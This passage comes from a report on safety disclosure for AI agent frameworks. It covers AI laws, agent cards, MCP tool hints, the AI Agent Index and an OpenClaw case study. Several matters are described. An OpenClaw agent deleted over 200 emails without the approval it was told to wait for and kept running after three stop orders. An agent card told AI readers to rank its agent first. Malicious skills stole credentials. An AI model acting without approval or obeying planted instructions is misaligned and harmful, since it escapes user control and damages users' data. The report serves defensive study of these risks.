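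The evidence that the forms leave out information is stronger than the evidence that they improve dialogue. Anyone can check whether a form contains a number, but the claim about dialogue rests on interviews with people who mostly belonged to the coalition or dealt with it, and the researchers worked with its leaders. The study also did not track whether the conversations led to better purchasing decisions. Still, a city negotiating a large contract plausibly gets answers to its questions. A bookkeeper who downloads a free framework has nobody to ask, so for them the sheet has to be sufficient on its own.

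The FactSheet was voluntary and its questions had open text boxes, so the study can't show how well a stricter form would work. Fields that accept only a number, a test name and a version, or "not tested" would at least make evasion more obvious.

### What the law now requires

Disclosure about the largest models is no longer entirely voluntary. Three laws are the most important:

| Law | Whom it covers | Maximum fine | Timing |
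|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above the same threshold | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |

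The EU law requires model providers to keep technical documentation for regulators and to publish a summary of their training data. They must also tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do. Providers of the most powerful models must test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 includes a standard documentation form. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider for supplying incorrect information. On paper, these powers are a stronger check than OSHA has on safety data sheets.

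SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

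New York's law is similar. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says that developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state's public records law does not cover the incident reports, so regulators may learn about failures that deployers never hear of. A drug insert, by contrast, has to list side effects that emerge after the drug goes on sale. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) adds that an Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

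There is little enforcement to judge these laws by. New York can't punish anyone under its Act before January. On 17 November, its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. The EU has had the power to fine model providers for only four months.

California has gone furthest. Its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September over incidents involving the company's models, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the same office, alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also accuses the company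 of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. Laws against deception are much older than SB 53, and the maker of an agent framework could face the same accusation if it advertised protections that did not exist.

The federal government may weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order doesn't itself cancel a state law, and New York was still preparing to enforce its Act in November 2026.

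None of the three laws requires a hazard sheet for an agent framework. The American thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train a model, and frameworks are not trained. OpenAI and Anthropic are large enough to fall under these laws as model developers, but an independent company that builds a framework on their models does not. New York also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and an agent that deletes a firm's accounts does far less harm than that.

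The EU's rules for general-purpose models would mostly entitle a framework maker to receive information about the model, rather than require it to disclose information. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, come closer to requiring disclosure, because suppliers of components for such systems must agree in writing on what information they will provide. But suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt, which leaves out many of the frameworks that small firms are likely to install.

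### NIST's draft standard

A common format for these documents may eventually come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is the first public draft of NIST AI 300-1, released in July. It has one template for datasets and one for models, and guidance on keeping documents correct, current and easy to understand. NIST invited comments until 16 September and plans to publish a final version. It will then submit the text to an American standards committee, which may propose it as an international standard.

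The standard would be voluntary, but a developer that claimed to follow it would have to meet its requirements, so a reader could check the claim against the template. The draft also acknowledges that detailed test results can help attackers as well as buyers.

The draft leaves out whole AI systems because NIST considers documentation of them less mature. It defines a model as only the architecture and parameters, which excludes the classifiers developers put around it. Under that definition, the documentation for Fable 5.1 could omit the mechanism that passed requests to Opus 4.8, even though every successful attack by the stronger coding program came through that mechanism. Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST found no principled way to include some of these components and exclude others, and they ask reviewers for suggestions.

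The draft lets other groups add fields to its templates for a particular purpose, using extensions called "profiles". A standards group could do the same for different kinds of agent framework, but it would first have to write the basic template, including the fields for tools, permissions and default settings.

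## Agent cards and the AI Agent Index: what agent developers disclose now

Several formats for describing agents and their tools already exist, although nobody designed them as hazard disclosures. Two of them are called "agent cards". In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent card is a short file that a developer publishes so that other agents can find the developer's agent and send it work. In the AI Agent Index, an agent card is a record that outside researchers compiled about a product, for people to read.

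### What an A2A agent card contains

Google released A2A in April 2025 and later contributed it to the Linux Foundation. Suppose one of the bookkeeper's suppliers runs an agent that answers questions about invoices. The bookkeeper's agent can fetch the supplier's card from a standard address on the supplier's website, read it and decide whether to send a question, without a person having to look at the card.

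Version 1.0 of the protocol defines 14 fields, eight of them required, as Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, set out. The supplier might fill in the main ones like this:

| Field | Required? | In the supplier's card |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | No | The supplier's name and website |
| Description | Yes | "Answers customers' questions about invoices" |
| Skills | Yes | "Look up an invoice", with a description and sample requests |
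| Supported interfaces | Yes | The address that accepts requests, and the protocol to use |
| Capabilities | Yes | Whether the agent can stream its answer piece by piece |
| Security schemes | No | How a caller must prove its identity |
| Signatures | No | A cryptographic signature over the card |

The remaining fields cover the agent's name and version, the formats it accepts and returns, the security requirements for callers, a link to documentation and an icon. Layouts vary a little. Google Cloud's field reference, for example, has one main address and a list of additional interfaces.

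The "capabilities" field of an agent card describes the connection. In a sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation, it states that the agent supports streaming but not push notifications. A security reviewer can learn what the agent does only from the free text of the card's description and skills, and the sample agent's single skill has the description "Say hi."

No field in the card covers the permissions behind a skill, the actions that need a person's consent or the results of any test. This suits A2A's purpose, since a calling agent mainly needs to know where to send a request and in what form. But the card for the supplier's agent could be complete without disclosing that the agent has permission to delete every invoice in the supplier's system.

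### What a signature proves

A signature lets the reader check that nobody has altered the card since the publisher signed it. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the mechanism, which works roughly as follows:

1. The publisher's software rewrites the card in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces.
2. It computes a signature over that text with a private key and attaches it to the card, along with the name of the matching public key and the address where readers can fetch it.
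3. The reader's software rebuilds the standard text, fetches the public key and checks the signature. If anyone has changed a character of the signed text, the check fails.

Signing a card protects against tampering. AG2's *Card Signing*, documentation for an open-source agent framework, explains that someone who alters a card could redirect requests to another server, remove the login requirement or advertise abilities the agent doesn't have. In AG2, signing and verifying are optional and turned on separately, so a publisher can sign a card that no reader checks. The reader also has to know that the key belongs to the supplier, because an impostor can sign a card with their own key.

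A valid signature on an agent card shows only who published the text and that it has not been altered. If a supplier writes that its agent "never stores customers' questions" and the agent stores all of them, the signature is still valid. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also point out that correctly signed cards can contain deceptive claims.

A signature would still be useful on a hazard sheet, because a maker could not easily deny having published a signed statement. This would help a customer or regulator who later found that the statement was false.

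### 310 cards on 36 million domains

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards at the standard address and found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. A2A is probably more common than this suggests, because companies can also use it between internal agents that outsiders can't reach. All six products in the AI Agent Index that support A2A are enterprise platforms.

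Two of the researchers read all 310 cards and classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. They agreed on 300 cards before discussing the rest. One card on a cryptocurrency site included an instruction to any software reading it that its agent "should be the top recommendation". A language model reading the card may follow that instruction. Vendors who filled in the GovAI FactSheet also treated the form as advertising, but their readers were people, who can discount a boast.

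The researchers judged only the text of the cards and did not run the agents. "Benign" therefore means that a card contained nothing obviously manipulative, but its claims could still be false.

They also had nine language models judge the same cards. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and 5% of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also 46% of the benign ones. Automated screening of disclosure text therefore seems feasible, but its usefulness depends heavily on the model.

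### Hints about tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. A program called a server offers one or more tools, and gives the agent each tool's name, a description and the inputs it expects. Since March 2025 the server's author has also been able to attach four yes-or-no hints about what a tool does. They are the closest thing agents have to the standard hazard statements on chemicals. The maintainers, writing as Model Context Protocol (2026), list them with their default values:

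| Hint | Meaning | If the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | Software should assume it makes changes |
| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite, not just add | Assume yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | Assume no |
| Open-world | It deals with outside systems, such as the web | Assume yes |

The defaults are cautious, so a tool without hints counts as potentially destructive. This is better than the rule in most safety documents, where a reader can easily take a blank to mean there is no hazard.

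In the maintainers' example, a user asks an agent to clean up old files. The agent picks a tool marked as destructive, and the application shows the user a list of files before deleting anything. A read-only tool from a trusted source might run without a confirmation prompt.

But the specification tells applications to consider the hints "untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". A server's developer can mark a tool as read-only even if its code deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how an application could use a hint it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that applications should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call everything a hint and let each application decide how much weight to give it.

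Hints can therefore work well inside a company that writes its own tools. They work least well for a bookkeeper who installs a stranger's tool from the internet, because a dishonest author has an incentive to choose the most reassuring values. The maintainers recommend sandboxing or network controls when someone needs a guarantee.

Even accurate hints describe one tool at a time, so they don't cover the hazards Willison described, which come from combining tools. In March 2026, five proposals for new hints or related features were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data. Some are meant to help applications detect dangerous combinations of tools.

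### How many tools carry hints, and whether they matter

Estimates of how many tools have hints differ widely.

| Study | Tools examined | Tools with at least one hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* | 98,291 | 74% |
| *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) | 2,766 | 41% |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) | 1,856 | 18% |

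The highest figure is misleading because a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools in that census and set all four hints on every one. When Trofimov and Novikov excluded that publisher, about 53% of tools had hints. The remaining differences probably reflect how each team chose its servers. In the random draw, 72 servers had hints on all their tools and 122 had no hints, so a few authors with many tools can change the average a lot.

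Trofimov and Novikov also found that only 3.1% of tools carried a hint that they were destructive, and the share barely changed when they excluded the dominant publisher. Some of the other tools are harmless, but the census recorded only what tool authors declared, so we can't tell from it how many destructive tools lack the hint.

Hints help only if the application acts on them. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 41 open-source applications and development kits that use MCP tools. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive had no effect on ordinary tool calls under the default settings. Some of these programs asked the user for approval regardless of the marking, and others never asked. OpenAI's Codex, an exception, asks for approval unless a tool's hints mark it as low-risk.

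Many applications also have no approval step for a hint to trigger. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that only 37.2% of 1,723 applications on GitHub made the agent wait for approval before running a tool. Confirmation prompts may well be the most common use of hints, as the maintainers say, but most applications in these samples ignore hints.

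A tool can also change after the user has approved it. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised, and two in five of those had done so silently. The official registry does not keep versions of the tool definitions and has no list of recent changes like the one in a drug insert, so the bookkeeper's firm could review a tool in January and have no simple way to see what had changed by June.

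### Tool descriptions that do not match the code

Most of an agent's information about a tool comes from the tool's written description. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers. Their program collected the code behind each tool and asked a language model, in separate queries, whether the description was consistent with the code and whether it was inconsistent. A third query resolved any conflict between the answers.

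The program found a mismatch in 1,907 tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one. A mismatch could be as basic as a tool that claimed to fetch weather forecasts but fetched exchange rates. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

The true share is probably higher. The researchers checked 400 of the program's verdicts by hand. Of 200 tools it had flagged, 8 had no mismatch, and of 200 it had passed, 5 had one. Because the program passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged, these error rates imply that it missed more mismatches than it falsely reported. Applying the rates to all the tools with descriptions raises the share with a mismatch from 11% to about 13%.

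These mismatches are not equally dangerous. In the most common kind, at 35% of cases, the description included something the code did not do. That wastes the user's time and may lead an agent to choose the wrong tool, but it is less dangerous than a description that conceals a hazard.

Undeclared side effects made up about a quarter of the cases, or roughly 470 tools. They include changing files or settings, using far more computing resources than expected and sending data to an outside service. Shi and colleagues describe a tool that searches local files by name and also uploads the search terms. If the bookkeeper searched for a client's name, a third party would receive it. A hazard sheet should treat undeclared side effects much more seriously than overstated features.

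About 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, and a server with several mismatches usually repeated the same type. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because server authors reuse their own templates and habits. They also point out that a description can become wrong without dishonesty, when an author updates the code and forgets to update the text.

The study covered only servers written in Python. Its method requires the source code, so a buyer can't repeat it for a tool that runs on someone else's computer.

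### Policy Cards: rules for one deployment

A2A cards and MCP hints describe what an agent or tool can do. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a file that sets out what an agent must and must not do in a particular deployment. Its core is a list of rules, each with five parts. The bookkeeper's firm might write one like this:

- Subject: the invoice agent
- Action: send
- Resource: email
- Condition: the recipient is outside the firm
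- Effect: require escalation

A rule can allow the action, deny it or require escalation to a person. Any exception to the rule needs a named approver, a reason and an expiry date.

Rules take up one of the card's ten sections. The other nine cover:

1. the card's name, version and dates
2. the deployment and jurisdiction it applies to
3. the laws and company policies behind it
4. actions the agent must always take, such as notifying someone
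5. what to log and how long to keep it
6. performance limits, including some that trigger an automatic failure
7. how the firm may change the card
8. links to standards and laws such as the EU AI Act
9. related documents, such as the model card

Mavračić presents this as something existing documents lack, because model cards and system cards describe a product without binding anyone. Pesticide labels both describe a product and bind its user, whereas under Mavračić's scheme the deployer writes instructions that the agent must follow.

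For agents, it makes sense to separate writing a rule from enforcing it. A framework maker can't write the rule about outside recipients for the bookkeeper's firm, because it can't know who counts as an outsider there, but it can disclose whether its framework can enforce such a rule.

A framework's ability to enforce a Policy Card matters more than the card itself. Mavračić writes that agents with different Policy Cards will behave differently even if they use the same model, which is true if the framework blocks forbidden actions. If the framework only pastes the card into the model's instructions, the model can misread it or a successful prompt injection can override it. The accompanying validator checks that a card has all its sections, that its dates make sense and that its parts agree, but it can't check whether the framework enforces any of the rules.

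### What the AI Agent Index recorded

Developers write A2A cards, tool hints and most tool descriptions themselves, but outside researchers compiled the AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues looked for what developers had disclosed about 30 widely used or commercially important agents: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, including which model it uses, when it needs approval, how a user can stop it and whether anyone has tested its safety.

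Seven researchers compiled the AI Agent Index, each covering certain fields for all the agents, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. They used only public information and correspondence with the developers, and did not test the agents. They gave each company four weeks to correct its entries, but only 23% responded and only four gave substantive comments, according to the index's *Further Details*.

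Eight of the Index's 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%), compared with 17% of all 1,350 entries in the Index. The share of safety entries without public information was highest for enterprise platforms, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat applications at 44%.

Other figures show what was missing:

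- 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from the developer's own safety tests.
- 23 had no information on testing by third parties.
- 9 had no documented protections against harmful actions.
- 4 could act on their own but had no documented way to stop them.

Only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card written for the agent itself. The paper's main findings and the website count these four, although the paper's case study of ChatGPT Agent counts two. All four are among the 13 agents that the AI Agent Index places at the frontier of autonomy, so the other nine disclosed no safety tests of the agent as a whole.

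Developers can clearly disclose more. The Index had information in all eight safety fields for Claude Code, but in only one each for Manus and Moonshot AI's agent. Completed entries across the whole Index averaged 14 words, so length is a weak reason to leave fields blank.

### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze

Staufer and colleagues examined three agents more closely. They rated autonomy on a scale from 1, where the user directs the work, to 5, where the user only watches.

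| | ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | Comet (Perplexity) | Breeze (HubSpot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Chat application | Browser agent | Enterprise platform |
| Autonomy | 2 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 1 to 3 during set-up, 5 when events trigger it |
| Approval | Needed for sensitive steps such as checkout | None once the task has started | On by default, but automatic workflows can run without it |
| Containment | Runs on a hosted virtual computer with limited network access | None documented apart from defences against prompt injection | Tool permissions and user roles |
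| Published safety evidence | System card for the agent | No evaluation of the agent found | Security certifications, and a penetration test without published results |

ChatGPT Agent has the fullest disclosure of the three. OpenAI's system card for it covers misuse, hallucinations, cyber capabilities and several other risks. ChatGPT Agent was also the only product in the Index that signed its web requests, which lets websites verify where they came from. Even so, users may not realise whether they have asked a simple question or told the agent to act on a website, because the same chat window handles both.

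Perplexity's Comet combines the highest autonomy with the least safety evidence. Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no results showing how well Comet resists it. A user deciding whether to give Comet access to an email account would have very little safety evidence to consult.

Breeze is harder to judge because HubSpot's documentation, though plentiful, mostly covers compliance and data security. A certification such as SOC 2 gives customers some assurance about how a company protects their data, but it doesn't measure how often an agent updates the wrong customer record. HubSpot commissioned a penetration test but did not publish the method or results, so customers can't tell whether the testers tried to manipulate the agents or only to break into the platform.

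Breeze focuses on a company's internal data, which limits the damage an agent can do outside the firm. Comet moves between websites that Perplexity doesn't control, so the same amount of missing information is more worrying for Comet.

### What the Index leaves out

A blank entry in the Index doesn't show that a developer neglected safety, because the developer may have run tests and kept the results private for commercial reasons or to avoid helping attackers. The researchers used "none found" for missing information and "none" only when they confirmed that something did not exist. They read sources in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed documents in other languages. Still, deployers can't use unpublished test results to choose a product.

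The Index also describes agents only as of 31 December 2025, and its website still presents the 2025 edition as current. Some developers have probably published more since then, so the figures are better used as a baseline than as a description of the market today.

The AI Agent Index deliberately excludes development frameworks, which is its most important limitation for this report. To qualify, an agent had to work off the shelf, with little configuration and no software engineering skills. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI qualified because people can use them as soon as they install them. The Index leaves out kits such as LangChain and CrewAI, from which developers build their own agents. It also doesn't include OpenClaw, which attracted wide attention only in 2026.

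The selection also favoured well-known products and large companies. Small open-source projects have fewer people to write documentation and run tests, so their safety disclosure may well be worse. But anyone can inspect their code and default settings, which is impossible for the 23 of the Index's 30 agents that were fully closed source.

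## OpenClaw: what one agent framework's documentation said and what went wrong

OpenClaw is an open-source framework that runs a personal assistant on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created it, and its repository dates from 24 November 2025. By 30 January 2026 it had more than 117,000 stars on GitHub, according to ecosyste.ms. That week the project changed its name from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw.

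OpenClaw had a security page from its first weeks, but no hazard sheet. Old versions of its documentation survive, so we can compare what deployers could have read with what later went wrong.

### What it could do by default

The 25 January version of OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) listed what the assistant could do: run any shell command, read and write files, use network services, and message anyone if the user connected WhatsApp. The table combines that page with a correction Steinberger made the next day. The gateway is the central program that receives messages and runs the agent.

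| Part | Default in late January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shell and files | Commands ran directly on the user's computer, outside any sandbox |
| Approval gates | None for those commands |
| Messages from strangers | The agent ignored them until the user approved a pairing code |
| Memory | Transcripts stayed on disk, and all direct messages shared one session |
| Plugins | They ran inside the gateway program |
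| Network | The gateway accepted connections only from the same computer |
| Access token for the gateway | The set-up wizard created one; without it, any program on the computer could connect |

These defaults were fairly strict about who could talk to the agent, but they barely limited what it could do once it started work.

The agent didn't need a built-in mail tool to reach a mailbox either. If it can run shell commands, it can use any command-line mail program the user has set up. A sheet that listed only the built-in tools could therefore have left out the bookkeeper's mailbox.

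### Where the warnings stood

The December version of OpenClaw's *Security* (2025) called running an agent with shell access "spicy" and listed the agent's powers directly underneath. By 25 January the page had grown to 28 kilobytes, and the same list came after half a dozen sections on topics such as log files and browser connections. The page also said that no setup was perfectly secure and that prompt injection was "not solved".

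The documentation also described failures. On the first day, a friendly tester asked the agent to list the contents of the home folder, and the agent posted the whole list in a group chat. Few developers publish such accounts, which are the closest thing in these documents to a drug insert's list of reported reactions.

New users probably started with the README, the introduction on the project's front page. In an early README for Clawdbot, the security section came after the installation steps, covered direct messages from other people, and linked to the full guide.

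The documentation on shell commands was misleading. On 24 January, OpenClaw's *Exec tool* (2026) gave "sandbox" as the default place to run commands and "on-miss" as the default for approval prompts. A careful reader could easily have concluded that the agent worked in isolation and asked before running unfamiliar commands. Two days later, Steinberger explained in a documentation change (*docs*, 2026) that sandboxing was "off by default" and that, with it off, commands ran directly on the computer without approval.

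This was worse than a blank field. Like the advice to wear latex gloves with dimethylmercury, the original entry was specific and wrong.

### Exposed installations

If strangers can reach a gateway over the internet, they may be able to take control of the agent behind it. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives a later count of 40,214 from the security company SecurityScorecard, which rated 63% of the installations vulnerable. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, though this doesn't show that OpenClaw caused any of them.

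Later counts differ even more. longform.social cites 135,000 from SecurityScorecard in February and 63,070 from Censys on 31 March, and attributes the gap to different dates and methods.

OpenClaw's January security page had warned about this hazard, telling users never to expose the gateway without authentication. That page and Censys both describe a default that kept the gateway off the network, but Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard found OpenClaw listening on every network interface by default. Both accounts may be right about different installations. In October 2026 the project acknowledged that its container images, ready-made packages often used on servers, default to an exposed address. If this was already true in January, a single entry for "default network setting" would have been wrong for some users.

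The sheet would have needed to state who can control the agent once the gateway is reachable, which the maker knew at release. It's hard to tell how well the warning worked, because a scan can't count the users who kept their gateways private.

Mandatory authentication would have helped only some of the exposed users, since most of the installations Censys found already required a token. OpenClaw still introduced it, and by May the gateway refused connections if no authentication was set up.

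Outdated software was a harder problem. OpenClaw had fixed the reported vulnerabilities in its 29 January release, but according to Techzine, most of the installations were running older versions. A maker can't list an undiscovered flaw on a disclosure sheet at release. It could add the flaw later, but people who don't install updates are unlikely to reread the sheet, so automatic updates would probably have prevented more harm than the sheet.

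### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw users share add-ons called skills, which teach the agent new tasks, on a marketplace named ClawHub. Koi, a security company, checked all 2,857 skills then available for *ClawHavoc* (2026) and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Much of the malware stole passwords and cryptocurrency. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, though the malicious share had fallen from 12% to about 8%.

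Other researchers' figures were at least as high. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that just 12 accounts uploaded those packages. Security companies have a commercial interest in alarming figures, and they may define "malicious" differently. Even so, by Koi's first count, roughly one skill in eight was dangerous.

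Carelessly written skills were a separate problem. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports that Snyk, a security company, found exposed passwords or access keys in 283 of 3,984 skills.

OpenClaw's January warning about add-ons was correct but confusing. The maintainers told users to treat plugins as "trusted code" and, a few lines later, to treat installing one from a public code library "like running untrusted code". They presumably meant that a plugin has the powers of trusted code whether or not it is trustworthy. They also told users to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who could change them, but this would not have alerted the bookkeeper that a criminal might have written an invoice skill on ClawHub.

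A more useful entry would have stated who could publish a skill and who checked it. According to VPN Central, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish one. The project could have disclosed this without waiting for a test or incident, because it was ClawHub's own rule.

Such an entry might have deterred cautious users, but they couldn't have used it to identify which skills to avoid. Unit 42 explains that an installed skill gains complete control over the agent's identity. Giving new skills few permissions by default would have limited the damage, although it could not have contained malware that users installed outside the agent.

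The project responded quickly, partnering with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, by 6 February. OpenClaw Launchpad's *ClawHub Malicious Skills Report* also credits Steinberger with adding a way to report suspicious skills. By May OpenClaw was also scanning plugins before installation and blocking those with critical findings. But in June *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills, including two that stole data from Macs. No later count is comparable with Koi's, so it's unclear how much the scanning helped.

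### The deleted inbox

One of the best-known OpenClaw incidents involved no attacker, although SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* argues that the immediate risk is "not autonomy, but access and exposed infrastructure".

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been using OpenClaw to sort a small test inbox. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she connected it to her main inbox after weeks of good results. She told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, but it deleted more than 200 emails.

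In an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduced on 23 February, Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a framework shortens a long session to fit the model's limits. The shortened version no longer contained the instruction to wait. A screenshot shows that Yue ordered the agent three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it kept running commands. She had to run to the computer to end it.

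OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) also describes hundreds of deleted emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" them. The evidence is essentially Yue's account. One of the agent's comments in the screenshot mentions moving mail to the trash, so some of the emails may have been recoverable.

OpenClaw had documented the underlying hazard four weeks earlier, when Steinberger wrote that shell commands needed no approval by default. The screenshot shows the agent deleting mail with shell commands. Yue didn't mention her approval settings, but under the defaults her only protection was a one-sentence instruction that had to stay in the model's context.

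Few users would have made that connection from a note about command settings. The sheet would have needed a warning such as "Telling the agent to ask first does not create an approval gate, and the agent may lose this instruction in a long session." The maker could have found this before release by giving an agent the same instruction, filling the session until compaction, and checking whether it still waited for approval. Yue's test inbox was too small to reveal the problem.

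By May OpenClaw had added a similar warning to its documentation, which described instructions in the system prompt as "soft guidance only" and said that firm limits come from tool policies, approvals and sandboxing. But the warning was in a passage on prompt injection, where someone using an agent to tidy their own inbox is unlikely to look.

Yue had taken more care than many deployers would, so she might well have acted on a specific warning. An approval gate that was on by default would have been more reliable, because the framework would have paused before the first deletion regardless of what remained in the model's context. A prompt for every email would soon have become tiresome, but one prompt before any bulk deletion and a stop command that the framework enforced would have taken her very little time.

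### Defaults and documentation in late 2026

Version 2.0 came out at the end of August. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes shared cloud sessions and a rebuilt browser app, among other changes. But the most important default stayed the same, and in September OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* still stated that sandboxing was off and commands ran on the user's computer without prompts.

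| | January 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | Off |
| Approval for shell commands | Not required | Not required |
| Choosing "sandbox" when none is running | The command ran on the computer anyway | The command fails |
| Gateway without authentication | Open to any program on the computer | Refuses connections |
| Scan of plugins before installation | Users had to inspect the code themselves | Critical findings block installation |

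In May, OpenClaw called the lack of prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", because the product is for one trusted operator. A programmer who wants an assistant that works without interruption may agree. The maintainers also usually close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack gets past a boundary such as a sandbox or an access rule.

That is a normal way to run a security programme, but a deployer who read every advisory could still miss the hazard of unprompted shell access, because security advisories cover ways in which a product departs from its design, and this hazard is part of the design.

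The newer documentation is also more reassuring than the old. In October, OpenClaw's *Security* began by saying that the product "ships with conservative defaults" and that users who kept them would be "in good shape". Its examples concern the network, strangers and group chats, and the exceptions it names are container images and a few workplace chat channels. Users have to read a different page to learn about the missing sandbox. The opening fairly describes who can reach the agent, but it's poor guidance on what the agent can do, and the "spicy" warning of December 2025 would have served a beginner better.

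Some of the best disclosure is now in the software. One command shows which protections are in force on the user's installation, which no general document can do. ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a user's test, reports that the interface labels the standard setting "Default (Full Access)". ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises another test by the same user, in which the agent, running on a small model, could change and delete files outside its assigned folder. The built-in audit flagged the disabled sandbox as critical, but users have to know about the audit and run it.

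Protections can fail in practice even when the documentation describes permissions accurately. The security firm Trail of Bits found 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own announcement. Two were high-severity and none was critical. In some cases, permissions did not carry over correctly between the steps of a request. The auditors also concluded that revoking an agent's access must take effect even while a task is running. The project fixed all the findings it considered actionable.

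### Who is answerable for the documentation

In January 2026 Steinberger corrected the page on shell commands. By then OpenClaw had more than 16,000 forks, or copies that others can modify, and about 1,600 open issues. By August the project's listed developer was a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation. The project accepts contributions from the public, including ones written with AI.

Deployers get little help from the law. OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, which disclaims all warranties, and the EU's AI Act exempts suppliers of many free components from having to inform those who build on them. The AI Incident Database lists Steinberger among the alleged developers in Yue's case and Yue as the deployer, but this is an editor's classification, not a finding of fault.

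The maintainers who publish each release are in the best position to take responsibility for its documentation, because they choose the defaults and can reject a change that lacks an accurate description. A contributor can describe one change but may not know how it interacts with the others. The author of a skill should be responsible for what the skill does, and whoever runs ClawHub should be responsible for what they claim to check. A company that repackages OpenClaw with different defaults should document those defaults itself.

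Two months after its repository opened, OpenClaw already had several thousand words of security documentation and a tool for auditing settings. A short, accurate list of defaults on the front page would have taken far less work, so OpenClaw is a weak example of the concern that disclosure could be too much to ask of volunteers. The concern is more serious for a framework with one unpaid maintainer, but even that maintainer knows whether the framework requires confirmation before deleting a file.

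## What separates the disclosures that work from those that do not

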